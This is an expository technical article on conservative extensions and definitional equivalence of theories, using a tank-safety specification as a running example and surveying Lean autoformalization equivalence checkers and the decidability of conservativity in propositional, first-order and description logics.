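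In 2024 Ali Enayat and Mateusz Łełyk proved that the two theories are not definitionally equivalent, but they assumed the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. Chen and Meadows assume only that one of the two theories is consistent. Their proof uses the fact that second-order arithmetic can define a linear order of all its objects, because any two different sets of numbers can be ordered by the smallest number that belongs to one and not the other. If the theories were definitionally equivalent, the set theory could also define a linear order of all its sets, but it has models where no formula does this.

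Friedman and Visser prove that bi-interpretable theories are definitionally equivalent under two conditions:

- One of the theories can code finite sequences of its own objects. (A slightly weaker condition is enough.)
- Both interpretations represent each object by a single object, not a pair or triple, and translate "equals" as "equals".

The proof uses the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, by which two collections correspond one to one if each can be mapped one to one into the other. An interpretation of U in V may use only some of V's objects. Those objects are already part of V's whole domain, and the round trip gives a one-to-one map from the whole domain back into them. Friedman and Visser show that a formula of V can define the correspondence. They use it to make the interpretation use all of V's objects, and can then make the round trips exact.

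The pairs that represented integers break the second condition. To apply the theorem, one can code each pair as a single number and keep only one representative per integer, (n, 0) or (0, n). The interpretations then meet both conditions, so suitable theories of the natural numbers and of the integers are definitionally equivalent.

The condition on equality is necessary for both interpretations. Friedman and Visser give two weak set theories that can code sequences and are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent. In one of them, different sets can have the same members. In the other, classes with the same members are equal, so interpreting it in the first theory requires counting different sets as the same class. Only this interpretation breaks the condition, and that is enough to prevent definitional equivalence. The theorem also does not apply to interpretations that use a quotient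 sort, such as one that counts sixty one-second moments as one minute, because they break the same condition.

### Why a more detailed world model should fail these tests

The split tank is not definitionally equivalent to the old tank under the engineers' translation, even without the 20-degree requirement. Suppose one valve is open and the readings are 110 on top and 90 at the bottom. Swapping the readings changes neither temp nor the valves, so by Padoa's method no expression in the old vocabulary can define top or bot, and the round trip from the new theory cannot succeed.

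The example of the second thermometer was meant to illustrate this. A test that rejects every specification with a more detailed world model would reject most useful revisions, even when the safety requirement had not changed.

Two whole theories can also be equivalent through interpretations unrelated to the intended translation, because the definitions only require that *some* pair of interpretations exists. With enough arithmetic in the vocabulary, one can pack two readings into one number by interleaving their digits. A suitable packing could make the old tank and the split tank definitionally equivalent, but it would decode a temp of 110 into two readings unrelated to 110. That equivalence would not show what the engineers need to know, which is whether their own translation preserves the requirement.

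### A two-way test relative to the new world model

The engineers want to allow new detail in the world model while checking that the safety requirement is the same. The old requirement φ is in the old vocabulary, so they have to compare its translation σ(φ) with φ′. Both sentences only matter in situations that the new world model allows, so either proof may assume W′. This gives two obligations:

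- *No less*: prove σ(φ) from W′ and φ′.
- *No more*: prove φ′ from W′ and σ(φ).

If both proofs succeed, φ′ and σ(φ) agree in every situation that W′ allows. The first obligation is the familiar one for φ. The second is also a single sentence to prove, and it covers requirements in the new vocabulary, which conservativity does not cover. Both obligations take W′ as given, so they don't settle whether W′ may contradict W.

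Here are four versions of φ′ for the split tank. W′ contains only the rule that A and B are never both open, and σ sends temp to the larger of top and bot.

| φ′ requires | No less | No more |
|---|---|---|
| A valve open if either end is above 100 | Holds | Holds |
| A valve open if the top is above 100 | Fails: 90 on top, 120 at the bottom, valves shut | Holds |
| A valve open if either end is above 95 | Holds | Fails: both ends at 98, valves shut |
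| A valve open if either end is above 100, and the ends less than 20 apart | Holds | Fails: 80 on top, 50 at the bottom, valves shut |

So the test detects the 20-degree requirement that the conservativity check missed, and its failure gives the engineers a specific tank to consider. They may keep the requirement, but they will know that it is new.

They could also remove the failure by moving the 20-degree limit from φ′ to W′, treating it as a fact about how the liquid mixes. Both obligations then hold and W′ is still conservative over W, so the assumption passes every check so far, but it can hide a danger. Suppose φ′ requires an open valve only when the *top* is above 80. Given the limit, "no less" holds, since a bottom above 100 forces the top above 80. If the limit is wrong and the tank reaches 70 at the top and 105 at the bottom, φ′ allows both valves to stay shut. The only protection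 is to measure whether the liquid mixes that well.

A worse problem arises if σ(φ) and φ′ both follow from W′ alone. Suppose W′ includes the statement that neither end ever exceeds 100. Then σ(φ) is a theorem of W′, and so is "whenever either end is above 100, both valves are shut". Each follows from W′ and the other, so the two-way test accepts a φ′ that requires the opposite of φ. The engineers should therefore first check that W′ allows the tank to be above 100.

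### Two-way proof for statements in Lean

Mathematicians and AI researchers face this last problem when they use language models to translate mathematics from English into formal languages, a task called *autoformalization*. They have to judge these translations by the thousand. Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose core program checks every proof. When a statement already has a trusted formal version (the *reference*), a program can try to prove the model's version (the *candidate*) from the reference, and the reference from the candidate. Mathlib, Lean's library of proved mathematics, serves as W′.

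Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, proposed an influential version of this test called *bidirectional extended definitional equivalence*, or BEq. It extends Lean's *definitional equality*, under which two expressions are equal if Lean can turn one into the other by renaming variables, unfolding definitions and computing. Definitional equality alone is too strict for comparing translations. For a natural number n, it equates n + 0 with n, but not 0 + n with n. Despite its name, BEq has little to do with definitional equivalence of theories.

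To check one direction, BEq assumes one statement and tries to derive the other. It first runs a Lean command that searches the library for a fact that finishes the proof. If this fails, a language model with 20 billion parameters suggests proofs using only eleven commands. The proof must use the assumed statement. BEq accepts the pair if both directions succeed. For example, it can show that "the number of elements is even" and "the number of elements leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2" are interchangeable in a theorem about groups.

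Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 pairs of statements that experts had labelled. It accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the other 130. Definitional equality alone accepted only 8 of the 70. A majority vote among 16 answers from a larger language model found 60, but only 71% of the pairs it declared equivalent were. Requiring proof in only one direction led to between 16 and 26 false acceptances, depending on the settings. Without the limits on proof commands, and with 16 random attempts per direction, even the two-way test wrongly accepted three pairs.

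In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed series of proof strategies that runs on an ordinary processor. Their test, BEq+, appears in the published version of the paper, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025), along with ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 labelled examples. BEq+ recognised 48.3% of the correct translations in that set, compared with 30.9% for a simpler test that uses only library search. *ITPEval* (2026) similarly adapts BEq to judge translations between proof assistants, using fixed commands to make the results reproducible.

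### When both statements are already theorems

The statements in these tests are usually theorems, and any two theorems imply each other. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, give the example of "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean now has proofs of both, so it can prove that each implies the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly.

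To prevent this, BEq and BEq+ limit the search and check whether the proof mentions the assumed statement by name, but neither precaution is reliable. Yu and colleagues assembled 50 pairs of unrelated provable statements, such as "n · 1 = n" for numbers and "s = s" for text strings, and BEq+ accepted 94–96% of them. A stronger prover makes such errors more common. Among 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs labelled inequivalent, BEq+ accepted 2 with its standard strategies and 16 with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Luna.

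The simplest remedy is to check whether automation can prove either statement without the other. *AIProver* (2026) describes a version of BEq+ that does this and counts both directions as failed if either proof succeeds. It also reports the two directions separately, because it uses the results to train a model, and a near miss should score higher than an unrelated statement.

Another remedy is to inspect the proofs. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) counts two statements as equivalent only if a chain of permitted steps leads from each to the other. The permitted steps are logical rearrangement, rewriting with an equation or "if and only if" from the library, changes of variables, and simple weakenings such as dropping one half of an "and". Its auditing program reads the full proof that Lean checks, not just the commands that produced it, and rejects proofs that don't depend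 on the assumed statement.

The audit makes a large difference when a capable model writes the proofs. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions of the equivalence for 104 non-equivalent pairs. With no restriction on the style of proof, it succeeded for 45, and the audit rejected all 45. When they instructed the model to carry the content of one statement over to the other, the audit accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones. BEq+ accepted 245 of the 407 and two of the 104.

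These labels depend partly on the tool. Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent, and they reviewed 88 of those pairs because their programs had failed to accept them, though a person made every final decision. On the original labels, their model-free search recognised 51.4% of the equivalent pairs in the ProofNetVerif test set, only slightly more than the 48.8% recognised by BEq+. It had a clearer advantage in false acceptances, making none there while BEq+ made eight. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a suitable library fact could in principle link any two provably equivalent statements, so passing the audit is evidence that two statements say the same thing but does not prove it.

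Yu and colleagues define equivalence differently. For statements with assumptions, their program ACE requires equivalent assumptions and equivalent conclusions. For statements without assumptions, it compares the two sides of each equation or inequality. It can report that a pair is equivalent, inequivalent or inconclusive, so a failed search doesn't count as a difference. ACE accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs. However, among 787 pairs that Yu and colleagues' own review judged equivalent, it accepted fewer than 59% and declared about 32% inequivalent.

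For a safety specification, that criterion is too strict. "Whenever the temperature is above 100, a valve is open" and "whenever both valves are shut, the temperature is at most 100" exclude exactly the same tanks, but ACE's criterion counts them as different because their assumptions and conclusions differ. Someone translating a textbook may want to preserve that difference, but an engineer comparing requirements has no reason to.

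The same goes for redundant additions. Li and colleagues built 18 pairs by adding an easily provable claim to a statement, and BEq+ accepted all 18. These are translation errors, because the candidate contains a claim that the source lacks. But if φ′ repeats the rule that A and B are never both open, and W′ already contains that rule, the repetition excludes no further tanks. The two-way test is right to accept φ′, though the engineers must rerun it if they remove the rule from W′. Ordinary provability relative to W′ therefore works better for the tank than for translated theorems, provided that W′ alone proves neither σ(φ) nor φ′.

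### Program specifications and faulty references

A program's specification is closer to the tank example than a theorem is, because it describes what the program must do, and some programs fail to do it. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies two-way proof to 161 small programming problems. A language model reads a description in English, writes a specification in Lean, and must prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, no model completed both parts for more than one problem. *VERINA* (2025) describes a similar benchmark with a separate proof attempt for each direction, called soundness and completeness.

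Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran newer models on CLEVER and examined the failures. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 13 more problems, the English description had another defensible reading. Many references, for instance, left open what a program does on invalid inputs, while a model's specification might define it. The two specifications then can't be proved equivalent, even if the model's reading is reasonable. On the 80 problems whose reference was sound, the strongest system wrote a valid specification for 78 but could prove only 65 equivalent to the reference.

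Sosso and colleagues also found that the benchmark accepts a pair of specifications when no program can satisfy either one, because two contradictions imply each other. The two-way test for the tank has the same weakness, so the engineers have to show separately that W′ and φ′ are consistent.

Errors in references are common in mathematics too. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 formal statements in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a widely used benchmark. For the tank, the reference is σ(φ), so the engineers cannot use either the two-way test or the original proof obligations to determine whether the maximum or the average was the right translation of temp.

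## Can a computer decide whether an extension is conservative?

The answer depends on the logic. In propositional logic, where every variable is either true or false, a program can always decide whether an extension is conservative, but in full first-order logic no program can decide every case. Some logics in between have decision procedures, though the worst cases require far too much computation to be practical.

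### True-or-false variables

Suppose that at each moment the tank's controller tracks only whether the tank is hot, whether A is open and whether B is open. This gives eight possible states. W and φ allow five of them, excluding the two in which both valves are open and the one in which the tank is hot and both valves are shut.

The engineers now add a backup pump that starts whenever the tank is hot. It shares a pipe with B, so B has to be shut while it runs. With P for "the pump is running", the new axioms are

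hot → P

P → ¬B.

This extension is conservative if each of the five old states has a matching value of P:

for all values of hot, A and B that satisfy the old axioms, there exists a value of P that satisfies the new ones.

The state "hot, A shut, B open" has no match, because P would have to be both true and false. The extension is therefore not conservative, and "if the tank is hot, B is shut" is a witness. With finitely many true-or-false variables, the proof-theoretic and model-theoretic definitions agree, because a single sentence can describe any state completely.

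Checking every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Solvers for satisfiability (the problem of finding an assignment that makes a formula true) often avoid most of that work, but a "for all, there exists" question is probably harder, because each old state has its own satisfiability problem. Deciding conservativity is complete for the complexity class Π₂ᵖ, one level above satisfiability in the polynomial hierarchy.

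One can also remove P from the axioms and see what remains. Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, describe the simplest method: write the axioms once with P true and once with P false, and join the two versions with "or". With P true, the pump axioms reduce to ¬B. With P false, they reduce to ¬hot. The result,

¬B ∨ ¬hot,

is everything the pump axioms imply about the old variables. The engineers can read it directly, or have a solver check whether it follows from W and φ.

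Each eliminated variable doubles the formula, so removing twenty can produce about a million copies. If the axioms are already an "or" of simple "and" clauses, the unwanted variables can just be deleted, but converting axioms to that form can make them exponentially longer. Koopmann and colleagues give the example (p₁ ∨ q₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ∨ qₙ), which needs at least 2ⁿ clauses in that form.

### Eliminating two temperatures

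Elimination also works for linear real arithmetic, which has real numbers, addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. A program can eliminate variables even though it cannot list the infinitely many states.

Take the split tank at a single moment. The definition of temp, the rule W and the guarantee φ′ are as before. The engineers add two facts: a heater keeps the bottom at 20 or above, and the top is at least 5 degrees hotter than the bottom.

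temp = max(top, bot)

¬(A ∧ B)

top > 100 ∨ bot > 100 → A ∨ B

bot ≥ 20

top ≥ bot + 5

To find out what these imply about temp, A and B, eliminate top and then bot:

1. The top is always the hotter end, so temp = top. Replace top by temp everywhere.
2. The guarantee becomes "if temp > 100 or bot > 100, then A or B". Since bot is now at most temp − 5, the second condition never holds without the first. What remains is φ.
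3. The only other constraints on bot are 20 ≤ bot and bot ≤ temp − 5. A suitable number exists exactly when 20 ≤ temp − 5, which means temp ≥ 25.

The result is W, φ and temp ≥ 25. The old theory doesn't prove that the temperature is always at least 25, so this is a witness, even though 25 appears in none of the axioms. If the engineers drop the heater axiom, step 3 leaves only bot ≤ temp − 5, which some value of bot always satisfies. The result is then exactly W and φ, so the extension is conservative.

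One moment is enough here because each axiom concerns one moment at a time. An axiom that the top warms by at most one degree per second would link different moments, and the engineers would have to eliminate top and bot at all moments together. That is possible for a run of fixed length, but the number of inequalities can grow quickly. Step 3 combined one lower bound with one upper bound, but in general every lower bound must be combined with every upper bound. Ten of each give a hundred new inequalities, and the next elimination starts from those.

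### Why first-order logic is out of reach

A problem is *semi-decidable* if some program eventually answers "yes" whenever the answer is yes, though it may run forever otherwise. First-order provability is semi-decidable because a program can check all possible proofs in order of length. Conservativity is undecidable and, according to *A Modular Consistency Proof for DOLCE* (Kutz and Mossakowski, 2011), "not even semi-decidable".

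A witness that an extension is not conservative is a sentence in the old theory's language that the new theory proves and the old theory does not. A search through proofs can confirm that the new theory proves the sentence, but it cannot confirm that the old theory doesn't. Sometimes a small model shows that the old theory doesn't prove it, as with the tank that reached 110 degrees, but not every unprovable sentence has a counterexample that a program can find.

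Two kinds of extension show that neither answer is semi-decidable. Suppose the engineers add a description of some unrelated equipment, with its own sort and only new symbols. If the description is consistent, one can put a model of it beside any model of the tank, so the extension is conservative. If the description is inconsistent, the extension isn't conservative. A program that eventually confirmed every conservative extension would confirm the consistency of every consistent description. An ordinary prover eventually finds a contradiction in every inconsistent one. Running both would decide consistency, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

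If the engineers add one sentence s in the old vocabulary, the extension is conservative exactly when the old theory already proves s. A program that eventually detected every non-conservative extension would therefore detect every unprovable sentence. Running it alongside a prover would decide provability, which is also impossible.

A weaker logic can make implication decidable without making conservativity decidable. In several fragments of first-order logic, a program can decide whether one sentence implies another. Two of these are the two-variable fragment, in which a sentence may use only the variables x and y, and the guarded fragment, in which a quantifier may range only over things that some relation connects. *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) proves that conservativity is undecidable in both, and in every fragment of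 first-order logic that contains either one.

Their proof for the guarded fragment uses the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. For each program on a machine with two counters, they write an old theory that describes the steps of a run. The extension requires that the run either continue forever or contain an error in the counters. If the program halts, a sentence in the old vocabulary can describe its entire correct run. The extension rules out that run, so the negation of the sentence is a witness that the extension is not conservative. If the program never halts, the extension is conservative. An algorithm that decided conservativity would therefore solve the halting problem.

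So a tool that can answer every question about one specification may still be unable to compare two. In these fragments, no program can compute a limit on the length of the witness. If one could, it could test every sentence up to that length against both theories and so decide conservativity. Jung and colleagues also show that conservativity becomes decidable again for sentences that satisfy both restrictions.

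### Description logics and a web service

Description logics are fragments of first-order logic that people use to write ontologies. The standard one, ALC, has a vocabulary of *concepts*, which are properties of things, and *roles*, which are relations between two things. It combines concepts with "not" (¬), "and" (⊓) and "or" (⊔). It also uses roles to form the concepts ∃r.C, which describes things with at least one r that is a C, and ∀r.C, which describes things whose every r is a C. An ontology is a finite list of statements C ⊑ D, meaning "every C is a D".

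With moments as the things, and with Hot in place of a numerical temperature, the tank's axioms fit into ALC:

OpenA ⊑ ¬OpenB

Hot ⊑ OpenA ⊔ OpenB

Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, work through an example about web services. The original ontology has one statement, that every web service has a provider, an input and an output. A developer adds a special kind of service that takes an integer and an array:

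mywebservice ⊑ webservice ⊓ ∃input.integer ⊓ ∃input.array

integer ⊑ ¬array

This extension is conservative over the original ontology because, in any model of that ontology, letting the three new names apply to nothing makes both new statements trivially true.

Next the developer adds a user ID to the inputs:

mywebservice ⊑ ∃input.user_id

user_id ⊑ ¬array

user_id ⊑ ¬integer

This second extension isn't conservative over the ontology it extends. Ghilardi and colleagues show this with a *witness concept*, a concept in the old vocabulary that could have members before the change but can't afterwards:

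mywebservice ⊓ ∀input.(integer ⊔ array)

It describes a service of the special kind whose inputs are all integers or arrays. Such a service was possible before, but now one of its inputs must be a user ID, which is neither. The corresponding witness sentence is that every such service has an input that is neither an integer nor an array. The developer may well have intended this, but any application written for only those two sorts of input needs to be rechecked.

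### How the decision procedure works

Ghilardi and colleagues give a procedure for ALC that always finishes with the right answer. It searches for a witness concept by building up small descriptions of things and their relations.

For each description, the procedure records the *old type* of the thing described and the set U of *new types* that the thing could still have once the added axioms hold. The old type lists whether each concept from the old ontology applies to the thing. If U is empty, the description fits something that the old ontology allows and the new one forbids, so it is a witness concept.

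The procedure starts with descriptions of single things, then forms larger ones by attaching existing descriptions through roles. If two descriptions share an old type and a U, they are interchangeable as building blocks, so the procedure needs to keep only one. There are finitely many combinations of old type and U. When no new combination appears and U has never been empty, the extension is conservative.

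With k old concepts there are up to 2ᵏ old types, and with m concepts in the added axioms there are up to 2ᵐ new types and so up to 2 to the power 2ᵐ possible sets U. The running time is therefore exponential in the size of the old ontology but doubly exponential in the size of the addition. The problem is *2ExpTime-complete*, which means that doubly exponential time is enough and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

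This difference in running time suits ordinary maintenance, where someone adds a few statements to a large ontology. Standard reasoning in ALC already takes exponential time in the worst case, but reasoners still handle many real ontologies. The advantage disappears if the developer wants to protect only part of the old vocabulary, as the tank's engineers did when they removed valve B and cared only about sentences on temperature. This check can take time doubly exponential in the size of the old ontology, even if the addition is a single fixed statement.

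### Witnesses too long to read

A witness is only useful if somebody can read it. Ghilardi and colleagues show that the shortest witness concept can be triply exponential in the size of the ontologies. They construct a series of examples in which both ontologies grow roughly with n², while every witness has a length of at least

2^(2ⁿ · 2^(2ⁿ) − 1).

This is 128 for n = 1, 2⁶³ (about nine quintillion) for n = 2, and 2²⁰⁴⁷ for n = 3.

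*Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler example, for a weaker logic, that shows where the length comes from. The extension adds new concept names that serve as the bits of a binary counter. With n bits, the counter can reach 2ⁿ, which lets the added axioms restrict trees of that depth in which every branch splits in two. A witness must describe such a tree without the counter, because the counter's names aren't in the old vocabulary, so it has to include each of the 2 to the power 2ⁿ branches explicitly.

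A typical editing mistake probably won't need a witness this long. The web-service witness and all the tank witnesses each fit on one line. But the result does mean that a bounded search that finds no witness of up to a thousand symbols hasn't shown that none exists.

### From EL to undecidability

Other description logics leave out some of ALC's constructions or add new ones. *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, by Lutz, Walther and Wolter, examines when conservativity becomes undecidable. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung and Knorr, 2025) collects later results. The table uses the proof-theoretic definition, with witnesses in the same logic as the ontologies.

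| Logic | What it can express | Deciding conservativity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL, without circular definitions | "And" and "has some", with each name defined at most once | Polynomial time | Botoeva and colleagues |
| EL | "And" and "has some" | ExpTime-complete | Botoeva and colleagues |
| ALC | Also "not", "or" and "has only" | 2ExpTime-complete | Ghilardi and colleagues |
| ALCQI | ALC with counting and reversed roles | 2ExpTime-complete | Lutz and colleagues |
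| ALCO | ALC with names for individual things | At least as hard as 3ExpTime | Jung and Knorr |
| ALCQIO | ALC with all three additions | Undecidable | Lutz and colleagues |

Adding both counting and reversed roles does not change the complexity. Adding names for individuals raises it by at least one exponential. Adding all three features gives ALCQIO, for which the problem is undecidable even if the only form of counting allowed is "at most one". OWL-DL, a widely used ontology language, contains ALCQIO, so no program can decide conservativity for it in general.

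The undecidability proof uses a tiling problem. Given a set of square tiles and rules about which may be neighbours, no program can always tell whether some finite rectangle can be tiled correctly. Lutz and colleagues turn each set of tiles into an old ontology and an extension, so that a witness concept describes a correctly tiled rectangle. The name for an individual marks one corner of the rectangle. With it, the witness can also include the condition that two different routes through the grid end at the same square, which ALC alone can't express.

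The restriction to non-circular definitions at the low-complexity end of the table still leaves room for large practical ontologies. SNOMED CT, a medical ontology with more than 300,000 concept names, has roughly this form. Botoeva and colleagues describe a tool called CEX that compares two versions of such an ontology. It relies on a theorem that whenever two versions differ, they differ on some statement with a single concept name on one side. CEX can therefore give the user a finite list of affected names, even when infinitely many statements differ and some of the shortest witnesses are exponentially long.

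### Uniform interpolants

The formula left after eliminating the pump was a *uniform interpolant*. A uniform interpolant of a theory for part of its vocabulary is a finite set of axioms that use only that part, follow from the theory, and imply every consequence of the theory that uses only that part.

An extension is conservative exactly when the old axioms are a uniform interpolant of the new theory for the old vocabulary. One can therefore test conservativity by computing the interpolant and checking whether the old axioms imply it. If they don't, engineers can see from the interpolant everything that the extension added in the old vocabulary, whereas a witness gives them only one consequence.

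With true-or-false variables a uniform interpolant always exists, but in richer logics it may not. Put into tank terms, an example from Jung and Knorr adds a mode called Flushing to an old vocabulary that has Alarm and the role next, which leads from one moment to the next:

Alarm ⊑ Flushing

Flushing ⊑ ∃next.Flushing

Stated without the word Flushing, the consequences of these axioms are that every alarm has a next moment, that this moment has a next one, and so on without end. Each of these statements is stronger than the one before it, so no finite set of ALC axioms, and not even a sentence of full first-order logic, implies them all without implying something more.

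If an extension is conservative, the old axioms are a uniform interpolant, so an extension that has no uniform interpolant isn't conservative. But it is hard to show that none exists. *Foundations for Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting in Expressive Description Logics* (2011) proves that deciding whether one exists is 2ExpTime-complete, the same as deciding conservativity, and derives the hardness of one problem from the other. *Computation and Size of Interpolants for Hybrid Modal Logics* (2026) shows that existence is undecidable for every fragment of first-order logic that contains a certain hybrid logic (a modal logic that can name individual points). When an interpolant does exist, it can be triply exponential in size, even in EL.

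When a uniform interpolant doesn't exist in ALC, software can use a richer language. Jung and Knorr describe LETHE, a tool that adds an operator for endless repetition to ALC. It can then summarise the flushing axioms in one statement, "every alarm begins an endless chain of next moments". In this language a uniform interpolant always exists, and LETHE always finds one. Such tools have produced results for large, realistic ontologies despite the worst-case bounds. However, the operator isn't part of the standard language for storing ontologies, and most users find it hard to read.

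### The answer depends on the language of the witness

The earlier extension about the functions d₁ and d₂ was conservative in equational logic but not in first-order logic. An extension can also be conservative in one description logic but not in another.

Lutz and colleagues give an example about university lectures. In the old ontology, every lecture has a subject, and introductory lectures on theoretical computer science are lectures. The addition states that each of these introductory lectures covers automata theory and complexity theory, and that nothing is both. It follows that each has at least two subjects. ALC can't express "at least two", and the extension is conservative if witnesses must be ALC concepts. With number restrictions there is a witness:

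Intro_TCS ⊓ (≤ 1 has_subject)

This describes an introductory lecture with at most one subject, which was possible before the addition and is impossible after it.

(Ghilardi and colleagues make the same point with their web services, claiming that the integer and array axioms rule out a web service with only one input. They don't, because those axioms constrain only the special kind of service, and an ordinary web service can still have one input. The lecture example works because the lectures it constrains already have a name in the old vocabulary.)

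Besides counting, the ability to express "only" can affect whether an extension is conservative. Botoeva and colleagues start from an ontology in which humans eat something, and add that humans eat some food and that any food that is a plant is vegetarian. It follows that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. That sentence contains no new word, but it uses "only", which ALC has and EL lacks. The extension is conservative in EL but not in ALC.

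A witness in a weak language is also a witness in any stronger language that includes it, so a negative result still holds in the stronger language, but a positive result may not. If the tank's engineers check an extension in ALC but their verifier proves theorems in first-order logic, the verifier may use a new consequence about the valves that the check could not detect.

The engineers could try to settle the matter for every language at once by using the model-theoretic definition, which an extension meets exactly when it adds no consequences even in second-order logic. But whether an extension meets this definition is undecidable even in EL, the weakest logic in the table. For ALC, Lutz and colleagues show that even a machine able to answer every question of first-order arithmetic could not decide it.

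They also give a small example of what the model-theoretic definition demands. In the old ontology, everything has a main link and a spare link. The addition requires a main link to something red and a spare link to something that isn't red. Neither ALC nor ALCQI has a witness. But in a model with only one thing, both links lead back to that thing, which would have to be red and not red. This one model makes the extension non-conservative under the model-theoretic definition. If the links connect pieces of equipment, the engineers probably want to know about a machine that serves as its own backup, and a check confined to ALC would miss it.

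## Can definitions be restricted so that they never add anything?

No program can decide for every first-order extension whether it is conservative, but a tool can restrict definitions to forms that logicians have already proved conservative. Farmer describes such a form as a set of extensions with a rule that assigns each one a side condition. The tool checks that a proposed extension has the right form, then tries to prove the side condition in the old theory. If it finds no proof, it leaves the theory unchanged. Engineers therefore need only one proof, whereas the general question concerns infinitely many sentences. In almost every system, however, the method rejects many conservative extensions because they fit none of the accepted forms.

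### Naming an expression

An explicit definition gives a new name to an expression, as in temp(t) = max(top(t), bot(t)). The name must be new, and the expression must not contain it. Otherwise an engineer could define an alarm by

alarm(t) ↔ ¬alarm(t),

which is a contradiction. The expression also can't contain variables that the new symbol doesn't take as arguments. Suppose someone defines a symbol Hot, with no argument, by

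Hot ↔ temp(t) > 100.

As an axiom, this holds for every t, so the tank is either always above 100 or never above 100. The old theory did not imply that, and adding a log with one moment above 100 and one moment not above 100 would make the new theory inconsistent.

Higher-order logic needs a similar rule for types, which play the part of sorts. Provers in the HOL family, such as HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, allow type variables, which stand for any type. Gengelbach and Åman Pohjola (2022), in *A Verified Cyclicity Checker*, give the example of a constant defined as the number of elements of α, where α is a type variable. The constant would have to equal 2, the number of truth values, and also the size of every other type. Each type variable in the defining expression must therefore occur in the type of the new symbol. Such details are easy to get wrong. According to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*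 (2019), constant definitions could introduce inconsistencies in an early version of the original HOL system.

When a definition meets these conditions, every model of the old theory expands in exactly one way. The new symbol can also be eliminated from any sentence by replacing it with its defining expression. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) uses this elimination to justify constant definitions in HOL Light.

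### Naming something that exists

Engineers sometimes want to name an object without specifying which object it is. If the old theory proves that something has property P, they can add a constant c with the axiom P(c). Every model of the old theory contains such an object, so every model expands to a model of the new theory. They can add a function in the same way if the old theory proves that there is a suitable y for every x.

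Without the existence proof, an engineer could add a constant firstHot with the axiom temp(firstHot) > 100. The original tank theory doesn't prove that the tank ever overheats, so the axiom adds that consequence. In the theory that merged both valves into V by search and replace, the temperature never exceeds 100, so the axiom produces a contradiction.

(Farmer's printed definition asks for the existence proof in the *extended* theory, where P(c) makes it trivial. The procedure he describes looks for it in the old theory, which is the condition that matters.)

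The provers HOL4 and ProofPower provide this form as *constant specification*. The user supplies a closed expression for each new constant, then proves the desired property assuming that each constant equals its expression. For a warning threshold, the property could be 90 < warn < 100 and the expression 95. The prover adds only the property as an axiom, so nobody can later prove that warn is 95. *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (Gengelbach, Åman Pohjola and Weber, 2021) gives a more mathematical example, introducing the number e as the solution of a differential equation.

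ACL2, a prover for a logic of recursive functions, has a related mechanism called *encapsulation*. Suppose the engineers want to reason about every controller that picks one valve for each temperature. Inside an encapsulation, they define a *local* function that always picks A and prove that its result is A or B. ACL2 checks these steps in a temporary theory, then discards the local definition and keeps the function's name and the proved property. ACL2 would reject an encapsulation that required the result to be both A and B, because no local function could satisfy that property. In *Structured Theory Development for a Mechanized Logic*, Kaufmann and Moore (1999) justify the mechanism and prove general correctness properties of ACL2.

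The engineers can then apply whatever they prove about the unspecified controller to a real one by *functional instantiation*. They replace the unspecified function with the real one and prove that the real one satisfies the property. This replacement is a theory morphism, with the property as its axiom obligation. The ACL2 manual's example, *A small proof demonstrating functional instantiation*, starts with an unspecified operation that is associative and commutative and has an identity element. It shows that combining the members of a list gives the same result after reversing the list, then applies the theorem to multiplication.

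### Recursion

A recursive definition uses the new function in its own definition, so it needs a different safeguard. Number the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let hot(n) be the number of moments after moment 0, up to and including n, at which the temperature was above 100:

hot(0) = 0

hot(n + 1) = hot(n) + 1 if temp(n + 1) > 100, and hot(n) otherwise.

To work out hot(n), one steps back a moment at a time and reaches 0 after n steps. The side condition is a proof that the steps always end, which usually shows that some quantity gets smaller at each step and can't do so forever. If a tool dropped the condition, a user could define f(n) = f(n) + 1 and conclude that 0 = 1.

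The definition count(n) = count(n + 1) + 1 is less obviously wrong, because its recursion never returns to the same n. But it implies count(0) = count(k) + k for every k. If the values of count are natural numbers, count(0) must be at least as large as every k, which is impossible. Some definitions that never terminate are harmless, such as f(n) = f(n), which puts no constraint on f, but a tool that requires termination will still reject it.

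CoFI notes that definition principles of this kind reduce conservativity to proving a first-order theorem with induction. So the theory has to support induction. The axioms for zero, successor and order don't. They allow a second row of numbers, infinitely far from the first, and stepping back from a number in that row never reaches 0.

*Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2018) describes a more cautious approach used by HOL provers. A separate tool turns each recursive definition into a non-recursive one, then proves the recursive equations as theorems. These tools contain tens of thousands of lines of code. A bug in them can cause a correct definition to fail, but it can't introduce a contradiction unless the *kernel*, the small program that checks every step, also has a bug.

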